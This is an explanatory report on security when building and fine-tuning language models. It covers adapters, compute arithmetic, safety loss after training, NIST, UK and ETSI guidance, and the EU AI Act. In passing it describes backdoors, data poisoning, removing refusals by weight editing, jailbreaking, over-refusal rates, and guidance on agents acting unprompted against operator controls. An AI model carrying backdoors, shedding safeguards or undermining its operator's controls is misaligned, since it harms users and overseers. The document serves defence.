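# Security guidance for developing and fine-tuning AI models

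## What is fine-tuning, and what needs protecting when a model is built or changed?

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing AI model on a smaller, chosen set of data, usually to fit the model to one organisation's work. Most organisations adapt a large language model that somebody else has trained rather than train their own. Both those that build models and those that adapt them need to protect the model and its data from theft and tampering. They also need to protect the model's safety behaviour, which is what its developers trained it to do to avoid harm, such as refusing to explain how to make a weapon. Later training can weaken or remove that behaviour. Cyber security agencies, standards bodies and lawmakers now publish guidance and rules on these risks, and researchers have tested some of the recommended practices.

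An imaginary insurer wants a chat assistant to answer customers' questions about policies and claims. It downloads an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, which the developer has published for anyone to download, run and modify. The insurer then fine-tunes the model on 20,000 past conversations between customers and staff. The conversations average about 500 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one), or about 10 million tokens in total.

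### How a model gets its weights and its safety behaviour

A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that combines them with the input to predict the next token. At two bytes per weight, the insurer's model takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with a copy can run and change the model.

Pre-training sets most of the weights. The model predicts the next token in a stretch of text, and an algorithm shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the right token more likely. The developer repeats this over an enormous amount of text. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open Swiss model of 70 billion parameters, gives a figure of 15 trillion tokens, which is 1.5 million times the insurer's 10 million. The main run used about 6 million hours on GPUs, the chips that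 do the arithmetic, not counting failures and downtime. Including such overheads, the developers estimate that training takes roughly 90 days on 4,096 GPUs.

A freshly pre-trained model continues text, and it has had little training in what to refuse. Developers add that afterwards, along with the habit of following instructions, by three methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning: the developer supplies requests with good answers, and training makes those answers more likely.
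- Preference training: the developer supplies two answers to the same request, one better than the other, and training raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. A common version is direct preference optimisation, or DPO.
- Reinforcement learning: the model writes its own answers, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The successor to the Swiss model went through all three stages. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports 3.7 million text examples for supervised fine-tuning, about 349,000 prompts for reinforcement learning and about 246,000 preference pairs. Only about 16,000 of the 3.7 million examples (0.4%) show refusals and similar safe answers, and the developers left most of the safety behaviour to the later stages.

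Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, measured the effect of such training on OLMo 3 7B, a small open model whose developers released a copy from each training stage. They gave every copy harmful requests and had another model judge the answers. On the SORRY-Bench test set, 39.0% of answers were unsafe after pre-training. Supervised fine-tuning cut this to 3.0%, preference training raised it again, and after reinforcement learning it was 3.9%. On a second test set, AILuminate, the finished model gave unsafe answers about twice as often as the copy from the supervised stage (9.8% against 4.8%). So even the original developer's later training can undo some of the safety gained in an earlier stage.

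Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests, such as an insurer's questions about arson. OR-Bench tests for this with requests that sound dangerous but are mostly harmless. The 70-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5 refused 2.9% of the benchmark's hard questions after supervised fine-tuning and 67.6% in its released form, though Xu and colleagues point out that some of the questions deserve a refusal.

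If the insurer's model had a history like this one, the insurer's 20,000 conversations would outnumber the refusal examples from the supervised stage, and hardly any of those conversations would contain a dangerous request. But even harmless-looking data can weaken safety behaviour, according to the review of earlier experiments in *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

### Ways to change a finished model

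An organisation that customises a model can use the same three training methods. It also chooses how many of the weights to update. Full fine-tuning updates all of them and produces a new model as large as the old one. The organisation can instead train an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour without altering the original weights.

Two other operations need little or no training. Merging combines the weights of several models into one, for instance by averaging them. Compression makes a model cheaper to run, most often by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. At four bits per weight, the insurer's 140 gigabytes shrink to 35, with some loss of precision. Both operations change the weights, so test results for the original model may not hold for the new one.

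People often make these changes to models that others have already changed. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models, and traced which ones derived from which by fine-tuning, adapters, quantisation or merging. One IBM model had 146 recorded descendants, in a family tree five generations deep. A developer who picks a model from the platform may therefore be starting from the work of several strangers.

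### The arithmetic of an adapter

The insurer chooses an adapter, and the reason is mostly size. The bulk of a language model's weights sit in large tables, or matrices. Take one with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, a usual width for a model of this size. It holds 67,108,864 weights, and full fine-tuning can change every one. The best-known kind of adapter, low-rank adaptation, comes from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. Their method freezes the original matrix W and adds the product of two thin ones:

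W′ = W + BA

B has 8,192 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 8,192 columns, where r, the rank, is a small number that the developer picks. Implementations also multiply BA by a constant. At rank 16, each thin matrix holds 8,192 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, so the two together hold 262,144, or 0.39% of the 67.1 million in the full matrix. Their product is an 8,192 by 8,192 table, so the adapter can still shift every weight in the matrix, but only in the limited patterns that 16 columns and 16 rows can produce. Hu and colleagues conjectured that adapting to a new task needs no more than that. Training starts with B full of zeros, so the customised model begins as an exact copy of the base model the developer started from.

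Hu and colleagues used rank-4 adapters on only two kinds of matrix in the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which cut the file saved for each customised version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. If all the matrices in the insurer's 70-billion-parameter model had the shape above, rank-16 adapters throughout the model would hold about 70 billion ÷ 256, or 273 million, numbers and take up about 550 megabytes.

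Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer*, part of the documentation for its commercial fine-tuning service Tinker, gives a very rough rule for whether an adapter is large enough to learn from a dataset such as the insurer's 20,000 conversations. The adapter should have at least as many parameters as the data has completion tokens, which are the tokens in the answers that the model learns to write. The insurer has at most 10 million of those, since part of each conversation is the customer's. Adapters on 39 matrices would satisfy the rule, and adapters throughout the model have about 27 times as many parameters as it requires.

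Experiments by the same company support the choice. In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, adapters learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but fell behind once the data exceeded the adapter's capacity. They did worse when attached only to the attention matrices, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another, where Hu and colleagues had put theirs. Compared with running the model, full fine-tuning usually needs about ten times as many chips, while training an adapter needs only slightly more.

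Two models can learn a task equally well and still differ internally. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) compared the weight matrices produced by the two methods and found that their structures were very different. A safety result for a fully fine-tuned model may not carry over to an adapter, so the insurer has to test the version it will use.

After training, the insurer can keep the adapter as a separate file or merge it into the model by permanently adding BA to W. A separate file is easy to remove if something goes wrong. A merged model runs without extra computation, but its file no longer matches the one the original developer published, so the insurer loses a simple way of checking it.

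### Three routes to a customised model

The insurer could instead have sent its conversations to a fine-tuning service, where a provider trains the customised model and normally keeps the weights. In principle, it could also have trained a model from scratch. The approaches differ in who controls the resulting model.

| | Fine-tuning service | Open-weight model on own machines | Training from scratch |
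|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights | The provider | The insurer; the base model is also public | The insurer |
| Who sees the training data | The insurer and the provider | The insurer, plus any cloud company whose machines it rents | The insurer, plus any cloud company |
| Who can run tests | The provider can run any test; the insurer can send requests and read the answers | The insurer can run any test on the finished model, but knows its earlier training only from what the developer published | The insurer can run any test at every stage |
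| What it takes | A dataset and a contract | A few servers and some specialists | Thousands of GPUs for months, for a model of this size |

The first column has exceptions. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers trained adapters on Tinker, downloaded them and merged them into the base model elsewhere. A customer of such a service holds the adapter and has to protect it.

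Anyone who holds a model's weights can run some tests that customers of a closed service cannot. Before releasing Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues made "abliterated" copies, whose refusals they had removed by editing the weights, and examined how useful those copies would be for dangerous purposes. They reasoned that anyone who downloads an open model can remove its refusals by further training. The insurer could do the same, and so could a disgruntled employee or a thief.

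### What there is to protect, and from whom

Agencies from eight countries sort the weak points of an AI system into data, models, software, hardware and outside services in a joint guide, NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*. For the insurer's project they come down to six assets:

- Weights: the base model is public, so its theft costs the insurer nothing, but someone could alter the file before or after the download. An altered model may contain a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present in the input. If the insurer merges its adapter into the weights, the merged file becomes worth stealing too.
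- The adapter: it is small enough to copy in minutes, and together with the public base model it amounts to the insurer's whole product. Swapping the file changes the assistant while the base model still passes every check.
- Training data: the conversations contain names, addresses and medical details. Theft would be a privacy breach. Data poisoning, the placing of examples in the data to make the model misbehave, would damage the model itself. The data can also leak through the finished assistant, because attackers can sometimes extract training text from a model's answers or work out whether a given person's record was in the set.
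- Code: this covers the training scripts and the libraries they depend on. Some model file formats can hold program code that runs when a user loads the file. In 2024, according to NCSC New Zealand, attackers compromised a published AI library, and people who installed it unknowingly installed software that mined cryptocurrency.
- Test sets: a model that has seen the test questions in training gets scores that mean little, which is why Xu and colleagues screened their supervised data against 595 benchmarks. An attacker who can edit the reference answers can hide a fault in the model.
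- Credentials: passwords and access keys open the way to everything else on the list.

Each asset can be stolen, tampered with or leaked. The model can also lose safety behaviour during training that nobody meant to be harmful. An ordinary security review would miss this loss because nobody has broken in and every file is in place.

Different people can also be behind a failure. Outside attackers range from amateurs to states, and the research organisation RAND has defined five security levels to match. Insiders already have authorised access. The engineer who runs the training job, for example, could copy the adapter or slip a few altered conversations into the data. Suppliers pass their own problems on to their customers, and they tell those customers less than they used to. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found that the share of Hugging Face downloads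 going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

Mistakes can damage a model or its data without any attacker, and Xu and colleagues describe several of their own. They threw away the first training run of their smaller model, partly because the launch scripts had missed much of the English web text, mathematics and code. The files were scattered across personal directories, and nobody had a complete list. An automatic clean-up later deleted parts of the processed training data, which the team could rebuild only because it had kept the preparation scripts. In one trial, they repeated a small set of instruction data five times, and benchmark scores rose while safety behaviour got worse.

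The most serious mistake for safety came at the end of training. The team released the 70-billion-parameter model without its final training stage, which uses safety-related prompts to teach the model to follow a published charter of values, because that stage seemed to harm the model's mathematical ability. After the release, the team traced the problem to mismatched settings between two training runs for the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens.

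## What do official guidelines ask of organisations that build or fine-tune models?

Governments and standards bodies have published several sets of voluntary guidelines on securing AI models. Most apply both to the original developers and to organisations that adapt somebody else's model. They generally ask for an inventory, records of where data and models came from, limited access, new tests after a change, logs, and a plan for incidents. Much of this is ordinary computer security extended to datasets and weights. The guidelines cover theft and tampering far more fully than the loss of safety behaviour during fine-tuning. Binding law adds separate duties in some places.

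### The main documents and their audiences

Much of the later work builds on the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued in November 2023. Nineteen international partners endorsed them, according to the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). The government based that code on the guidelines and cites them under seven of the code's 13 principles.

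In SP 800-218A, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) extended its advice on writing secure software to developers of generative AI and of "dual-use foundation models", which are powerful general models that people could also use for harm. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes SP 800-218A as a list of the security-critical parts of a model, with good practices for securing them. A separate NIST draft, AI 800-1, covers the misuse of dual-use foundation models.

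*AI Data Security* followed in May 2025. The US National Security Agency wrote it with CISA, the FBI, Australia's cyber security agency and others. It is mainly for organisations that use AI in their operations, especially with sensitive or proprietary data, so it fits the insurer well. It covers three risks: data from outside suppliers, poisoned data, and data drift, in which the data a system receives in use gradually becomes less like the data it was trained on.

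Two of its recommendations apply directly to fine-tuning. Organisations should check data with cryptographic hashes, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), a law firm's summary. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and any change to the file produces a different string. The insurer could compute one when its privacy team approves the 20,000 conversations and again just before training. If the two differ, the file has changed and the insurer should set it aside. The agencies also want digital signatures on revisions to a dataset, including those from fine-tuning and user feedback, because a signature shows who approved the new version.

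Neither check can detect a fault that was there before the first hash because, as NCSC New Zealand and its partners point out, this kind of verification only compares a file with its source. If an employee slipped altered conversations into the set before the privacy team approved it, every later check would still pass.

China's national standard GB/T 45652-2025 covers the security of data for pre-training and fine-tuning. It is also voluntary, because "GB/T" marks a recommended standard.

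The most recent broad guide is the supply chain guidance published in March 2026 by agencies in Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. It is meant for organisations ranging from those that develop AI in-house to those that outsource everything and supply only the training data. The agencies want both groups to obtain and maintain an AI bill of materials, which is a list of what went into a system. For a model, it should include the sources of the training data and the known limitations. The agencies also recommend keeping a registry of model versions that the organisation has verified, tested and approved. Each entry in the insurer's registry would have to name the exact base model and the exact adapter, because changing either gives a different assistant.

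The same guidance covers contracts. A customer of a fine-tuning service could ask for limits on how the provider uses the customer's data for training, a right to audit the provider, and a clear division of responsibilities. These clauses matter most when the provider holds the weights and the customer can see little of how the provider protects them.

### From a UK code to a European standard

The UK government's code, published on 31 January 2025, defines a "developer" as anyone who creates or adapts an AI model or system, including an open-source one. The insurer is therefore a developer, although it did not train the base model. It is also a "system operator", because it runs the assistant, and a "data custodian", because it controls the conversations. A small team could hold all three roles, so it may end up checking its own work.

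The code uses "shall" for requirements that an organisation must meet to follow the code, and "should" for recommendations. Its provisions explicitly mention tuning in only two places. One requires developers to do their development and tuning in dedicated environments, with technical controls that enforce separation, and to keep training data that did not come from public sources in those environments. This means the insurer must keep its customer conversations off the servers that run the live assistant. The other mention recommends documenting the sources of fine-tuning data.

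Several general provisions also affect a fine-tuning project:

- Choosing the base model: the insurer shall assess the risks of an outside component. If it picks a poorly documented model, it shall record its reasons and put mitigating controls in place.
- Testing the base model: the insurer shall re-run evaluations on a released model that it intends to use, and so cannot rely only on the scores that the developer published.
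- Unneeded abilities: developers shall manage the risks of functions that the product does not use. The code gives the example of a model that handles several kinds of input in a system that needs only one.
- Updating: developers should treat a major update as a new version of the model and repeat the security tests.
- Recovering: the insurer shall create, test and maintain an incident plan and a recovery plan, and it should be able to restore a known good state. With a separate adapter file, that could be as simple as reloading the previous one.
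- Retiring the system: the insurer shall securely delete the relevant data and configuration details.

The government does not define a "major" update. A new adapter trained on 20,000 conversations surely counts, but a monthly update with 200 more might not. A developer could make many small changes without the code ever recommending a full new test.

The government also commissioned the *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* from Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the software company Kainos. The guide works through four scenarios, and the insurer partly matches two of them. In one, an organisation builds a chatbot on a model that it reaches through a provider's interface, so it never handles the weights. This resembles the insurer's product. In the other, a mid-size software company downloads an open model and trains it further to detect fraud, which resembles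 the insurer's training process.

In the fraud scenario, which is specific enough to copy, data scientists have access to the training data and machine learning engineers have permission to tune the model. A registry tracks versions, and tested models need approval before they go live. If fraud signals jump by 20%, the team investigates, isolates the recent training data and returns to an earlier version of the model. For a chat assistant, Sotiropoulos suggests an incident plan that covers inappropriate responses and jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that the model answers something it would normally refuse.

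The UK government always meant the code to become an international standard, and it submitted the text to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). ETSI first published it in April 2025 as a technical specification. National standards bodies from over 30 European countries then took part in an approval process, according to ETSI's *A world first* (2026). The resulting standard is EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). It has the same 13 principles as the UK code, and most of its provisions match the code word for word.

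ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting national standard. Estonia's version took effect on 31 December 2025. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), does not link the standard to any directive or regulation. ETSI has mapped the standard's requirements to the EU's AI Act and hopes the standard will help organisations meet the Act's cyber security provisions.

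The change of status helps a company like the insurer in practice. ETSI has a companion specification for assessing whether a system conforms, so the insurer could ask a supplier for evidence that its system meets a published test, or offer such evidence to its own customers. There is less evidence that conformance makes a system safer. In the UK government's consultation, 80% of respondents endorsed the proposed approach, and between 83% and 90% supported each principle. Those figures measure approval, and the code contains no measurements of how far its provisions reduce attacks.

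### How a NIST control overlay works

The code and the standard set out what an organisation should achieve and leave most of the method open. NIST's overlay project is meant to be more detailed. It builds on SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security and privacy controls that many organisations already use. Each control has an identifier, such as AC-06 in the access control family. A number in brackets, as in SC-07(10), marks an enhancement that strengthens a basic control. NIST also groups controls into baselines, or starting sets, by how much harm a security failure would cause.

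A control overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system by selecting the relevant controls, modifying them where the technology creates unusual risks, adding explanations, and filling in values that the catalogue leaves blank. For example, control RA-05 requires organisations to scan for vulnerabilities but lets them choose how often. In an outline for a January 2026 workshop, NIST (2026) proposes scanning when the system goes live, after significant changes to the model or its pipeline, and at intervals that depend on the risk. Under that wording, a new adapter would normally trigger a scan.

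The outline covers the use and fine-tuning of predictive AI, which classifies things or forecasts events rather than writing text. NIST bases it on two hypothetical cases. In the first, a company predicts equipment failures from sensor data and updates the model based on the maintenance the machines actually needed. In the second, an employer screens job applicants' CVs and updates the model after interviews and hires.

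To choose the controls, NIST starts from its catalogue of known attacks on machine learning and matches each attack to controls that could counter it. It assumes that the organisation already has a security programme and has put the baseline for moderate-impact systems in place. The outline contains draft text for 11 controls, of which five are in that baseline and six are not, and it lists 48 more that NIST might include. These are five of the 11:

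- AC-06, least privilege (in the baseline): people, services and models get only the access they need. NIST suggests that every training pipeline, live service and monitoring agent should have its own identity, with access restricted to specific datasets, model files and computing resources.
- CM-04, impact analyses (in the baseline): the organisation works out the effects of a change before making it. NIST extends the analysis to machine learning libraries and data pipelines, because a minor configuration change can significantly alter a model's behaviour.
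- RA-05, vulnerability monitoring and scanning (in the baseline): besides setting the timing, NIST wants scans to cover specialised libraries, which change often, and the various model files.
- SA-15(01), quality metrics (not in the baseline): the organisation sets standards that a model has to meet. NIST does not expect anyone to deploy a model that falls short of them.
- SC-07(10), preventing exfiltration (not in the baseline): the organisation stops data from leaving the system and tests whether an attacker could extract training data through the model.

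An analysis like the one in CM-04 might have caught the mismatched tokenizer settings that left the larger Apertus 1.5 model without its final safety stage.

SC-07(10) fits the insurer less well. NIST applies it to deployment and maintenance, assuming that data theft may have less impact during training and that ordinary IT methods may prevent it then. But the insurer's training environment holds the raw conversations, the base model and the new adapter together, and if the insurer follows the UK code, the conversations are kept nowhere else. An attacker would gain more by breaking into the training environment than by questioning the finished assistant, so the insurer should apply the control during training as well.

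### Two controls applied to the insurer

To apply AC-06, the insurer could divide its project into five automated jobs, each with its own credentials:

| Job | Can read | Can write |
|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Raw conversations | Cleaned dataset |
| Training | Cleaned dataset, base model | New adapter |
| Testing | Base model, new adapter, test sets | Test results |
| Live assistant | Base model, approved adapter | Conversation logs |
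| Monitoring | Logs | Alerts |

A thief who steals the live assistant's credentials could then copy the approved adapter and read the assistant's current traffic, but could not reach the training conversations or replace the adapter with an altered one. The testing job cannot edit the reference answers. NIST also expects the access a system needs to change over its life, so the training job should lose its permissions when the run ends. No setting can stop someone who fully controls the live assistant's machine from copying the weights, because the assistant must be able to read them to work.

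SA-15(01) requires the insurer to set its standards before it trains the model. NIST suggests including acceptable levels of trust in the training data and resilience against known types of attack. An insurer would naturally add a standard for accuracy, such as requiring the assistant to answer 90% of a set of policy questions correctly.

The insurer could also set a standard for safety behaviour. Suppose it gives the base model 500 harmful requests and gets 15 unsafe answers, or 3%. It accepts an increase of at most one percentage point, so the limit is 20 unsafe answers. After fine-tuning, the assistant meets the accuracy standard by answering 92% of the policy questions correctly, but it gives 40 unsafe answers, or 8%. The insurer does not deploy it because it exceeds the safety limit.

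The numbers in this example are invented. NIST lets the organisation define the metrics, and the draft text for SA-15(01) does not mention refusals or harmful answers. An insurer that measured only accuracy and resistance to attack could therefore follow the control exactly and still deploy the weakened assistant.

### Where the NIST project stands

The insurer has had to borrow these controls from an outline about another kind of AI, because the volume that would suit it does not yet exist in public. NIST plans an overview and four sets of overlays:

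- NISTIR 8605: overview and methodology
- NISTIR 8605A: using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- NISTIR 8605B: adapting and using generative AI
- NISTIR 8605C: security controls for AI developers
- NISTIR 8605D: using AI agents, singly or in groups

The insurer's assistant belongs under 8605B, and 8605C would suit the company that trained the base model. NIST released a concept paper in August 2025 and at first aimed to have a public draft of the first use case early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began that October. In its January outline, NIST moved the target for the overview and 8605A to April to June 2026, with the other volumes to follow through 2026 and 2027. In early December 2026, the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still had only the January outline and no public draft of any volume. NIST has said it will finish the series in 2027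 if it has the resources.

The page's title uses the project's new name. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told US federal departments and agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI", so NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS on 20 October. The new name does not limit the project to unusually powerful systems, and the planned use cases are the same. NIST did not change its earlier publications, so anyone searching for the guidance needs both sets of terms.

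On 9 November, NIST (2026) also released a draft of a new edition of the attack catalogue behind the overlays. The new edition focuses on attacks on AI agents, and comments are open until 18 December. The January outline labels each control with attack codes from the 2025 edition, so NIST may have to revisit those labels before it turns the outline into a draft.

Organisations can ignore the overlays even once they are complete. NIST describes them as a starting point from which users can take as many or as few suggestions as they like. For now the insurer can use the outline as a worked example, but the wording will probably change.

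### What the guidelines have in common

The broad documents overlap so much that an organisation could use one set of records for several of them. ETSI has already mapped its standard to Singapore's guidelines and to NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile, a companion to the overlays. The table compares three sets of guidance that cover the whole system and give enough detail to act on. In the NIST column, "proposed" means the outline lists a control but has no draft text for it.

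| Requirement | UK government and ETSI | NCSC New Zealand and partners | NIST outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | A full list of assets and their connections | Bills of materials for AI and software; a registry of approved models | AI software, data pipelines and model settings in the recorded configuration (CM-02) |
| Provenance | Sources of training and fine-tuning data; hashes for model components that others receive | Trusted sources; hashes and signatures for data and models | A provenance control (SR-04), proposed |
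| Least privilege | Separate environments for tuning, with minimum access | Minimum permissions for software; a review of who can reach data and models | A separate identity for each pipeline and service (AC-06) |
| Testing after change | New security tests after a major update | Tests of each new version before approval | Impact analysis (CM-04) and a new scan (RA-05) |
| Logging | System and user actions; changes to prompts and settings | Monitoring of inputs and outputs; infrastructure logs | Monitoring of all activity around data and models (SI-04(02)); event logging (AU-02), proposed |
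| Incident plans | Incident and recovery plans, with tests of both | A response plan for the AI supply chain; incident reports from suppliers | Alerts that lead to incident response (SC-05(03)); no control from the incident response family |

The gap in the last cell is smaller than it looks because NIST assumes that an organisation already has a cyber security programme. The overlay adds only what is specific to AI.

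The guidelines differ most in what they mean by "testing after change". The UK government and ETSI recommend a new round of security testing, RA-05 concerns vulnerabilities in software and model files, and NCSC New Zealand and its partners want to know whether the model still performs as expected. An organisation could do all three without testing how the fine-tuned model responds to dangerous questions.

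### Do the guidelines cover loss of safety behaviour?

The UK code and the ETSI standard address only indirectly whether guardrails still work after fine-tuning. Both define guardrails as rules that limit a system's outputs and behaviour, to keep it safe and in line with ethical or operational guidelines. The provisions mention guardrails once, in a list of things that developers should document, and none asks developers to measure whether guardrails still work after tuning. An organisation could infer this from the requirement to re-run evaluations on released models, or from the recommendation to watch for changes in behaviour that could affect security. But a team could also reasonably read "evaluations" as accuracy tests.

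Sotiropoulos's guide to the UK code explicitly places the misuse of AI models outside its scope, but notes that good security also makes misuse harder. For instance, limiting how many requests a user can send would slow somebody who was using a chatbot to produce misinformation. Such measures restrict the user but do nothing to keep the model's own refusals intact.

NCSC New Zealand and its partners come closer to addressing the problem. They advise testing fine-tuned models regularly, because these run a higher risk of drift and loss of performance. They also advise organisations to choose base models whose developers are open about their safety evaluations. But those evaluations describe the model before the insurer changes it, and performance is a poor guide to safety behaviour afterwards. In the Apertus 1.5 trial with repeated instruction data, the two moved in opposite directions. The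 same agencies suggest fine-tuning as a way to disrupt tampering in a downloaded model, and the drawback they mention is reduced performance.

Newer US guidance covers models that misbehave without an attacker, but in a different setting. NIST, NSA and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* in October 2026. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. It covers incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that undermine the operator's controls. Developers should monitor for such activity, be able to shut it down, keep the evidence, and strengthen containment before they restart the agent. The insurer's assistant would probably fall outside this definition if it told a customer how to make a weapon, because the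 customer had asked it to.

NIST's planned volume for developers is the most likely place for fuller coverage. NIST intends to link the controls in its catalogue to the practices in SP 800-218A and in the draft on misuse risk, if resources allow. Until then, an organisation that fine-tunes a model has to add the missing test itself, by giving the model the same harmful requests before and after training and deciding in advance how much change in the responses it will accept.

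## Who is responsible when one organisation trains a model and another changes it?

In practice, whoever holds a model's weights has to supply most of its protection, because nobody else can. Legal responsibility depends on other factors. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that fine-tunes somebody else's general-purpose model takes on a model developer's duties only if it changes the model significantly, and the main test is how much computing the change used. The insurer's training run is about 500,000 times too small to meet that test. US state laws on the most advanced models are unlikely to reach the insurer either. Contracts have to settle much of the remaining responsibility, but a company that downloads an open-weight model usually has only a licence.

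### The controls that come with the weights

Microsoft and NVIDIA published a joint paper for businesses in October 2026, which Scovetta (2026), a security manager at Microsoft, announced in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. The two companies sort the risks into five categories and 30 more specific types, as Markovic (2026) reports in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. These are the five categories, each with an example of what it could mean for the insurer:

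- Cybersecurity: the downloaded model contains a backdoor.
- Data protection: the assistant repeats one customer's medical details to another.
- Content: the assistant explains how to make a weapon.
- Human and AI interaction: a customer trusts a wrong answer about flood cover and goes without it.
- Bias: customers who write in imperfect English get worse answers.

None of these risks is unique to open models. "Weight openness alone does not determine an AI system's risk," according to the paper, because the risk also depends on the model, its use and the safeguards around it. With the same weights, the insurer's model would be less dangerous as a search tool for 50 employees than as a public chat assistant. The claim is sound for a single company's deployment, but it matters less to the original developer, who cannot recall published weights or stop strangers from removing the refusals.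 Microsoft and NVIDIA also sell the cloud services and chips that businesses use to run open models, so both gain if businesses are comfortable using these models.

Whether a model is open or closed affects who provides its controls. Closed models often come with guardrails and security monitoring that the provider runs. Open-weight models often arrive as files alone, and the original developer can no longer enforce its safeguards everywhere. Microsoft and NVIDIA also warn that fine-tuning, merging or compression can weaken a model's protections without hurting its performance on ordinary tasks. They advise companies to establish where a model came from before testing its behaviour, and to record a missing signature as an unresolved risk.

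The law firm Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* gives a fuller list of the jobs that pass to a company that runs the model itself. The company has to control access, maintain the servers, monitor use, filter inappropriate content and deal with vulnerabilities. It also has to meet privacy, breach-notification and cyber security rules without the help that a hosted provider's data terms might give.

The insurer could hand some of this work to a host that runs the model on its own machines. Such hosts may offer support, established security controls and contractual protections. But the insurer would then have to supervise another supplier, which may see questions from the insurer's customers. The host also has no particular reason to know that a new adapter has weakened the model's refusals. Only the insurer knows what it trained the model on and what the assistant is for, so it is still best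 placed to test the result.

### When a downstream developer becomes a provider under the AI Act

The AI Act places most duties for a general-purpose model on its "provider". This is the organisation that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. The provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

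The Act does not specify when a company that modifies a model becomes its provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a downstream developer becomes the provider only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold for such a change is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. The new provider's documentation, copyright policy and summary then need to cover only the modification. If the original model posed systemic risk, the modified one is treated as posing it too, and the downstream developer also takes on the heavier duties.

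For large language models of the usual kind, the Commission gives this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process a token and four more to work out how the weights should change. Suppose the developer trained the insurer's 70-billion-parameter base model on 15 trillion tokens:

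- Original training: 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations
- One-third line: 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations
- The insurer's run: 6 × 70 billion × 10 million = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations

The insurer's run uses about 1/500,000 of the computing needed to reach the threshold. The Commission assumes, in one example, a chip with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, running at half that speed on average. The insurer's run would take about 2.4 hours on that chip, while reaching the threshold would take 1.2 million hours. Three passes through the conversations would triple the insurer's figure, because repeated data counts each time. The formula somewhat overstates the computing for an adapter, since most of the weights stay frozen.

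P is the same in both runs, so it cancels out and the test compares amounts of data. The insurer would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens to cross the threshold. The Commission chose a relative threshold partly so that people who modify small models and people who modify large ones get equal treatment.

A company that does not know how much compute was used to train the original model, and cannot estimate it, uses a fixed threshold. This is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the base model poses systemic risk, and otherwise a third of 10²³, the amount above which the Commission generally treats a language model as general-purpose. If the developer had not disclosed how many tokens it used, the insurer's threshold could drop to 3.3 × 10²² operations, 63 times lower. The insurer's compute would still be nearly 8,000 times below the threshold, but a company that used much more compute could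 become a provider simply because it chose a poorly documented model.

The Commission does not say whether successive modifications are counted together. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, advises companies to keep a running total in case they are. Even if they are, the insurer would need more than 40,000 years to reach the threshold at one run of this size a month.

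### Becoming a provider with little or no training

A company can also become a provider without using much computing power. If the original developer has clearly excluded its model from the EU market, and a company builds the model into a product there anyway, the Commission regards that company as the model's provider. The insurer should therefore check the licence for such an exclusion before downloading a model. Orrick also reads the guidelines as suggesting that a company becomes the provider if it puts a modified model on the market under its own name. On that reading, an insurer that published its merged model for other insurers would become its provider.

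Responsibility also depends on what a product is for. The Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, meaning finished products for sensitive uses such as recruitment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes a company that uses a general-purpose chat system to build a tool for ranking job applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though it only wrote a prompt template and did not change the model's weights.

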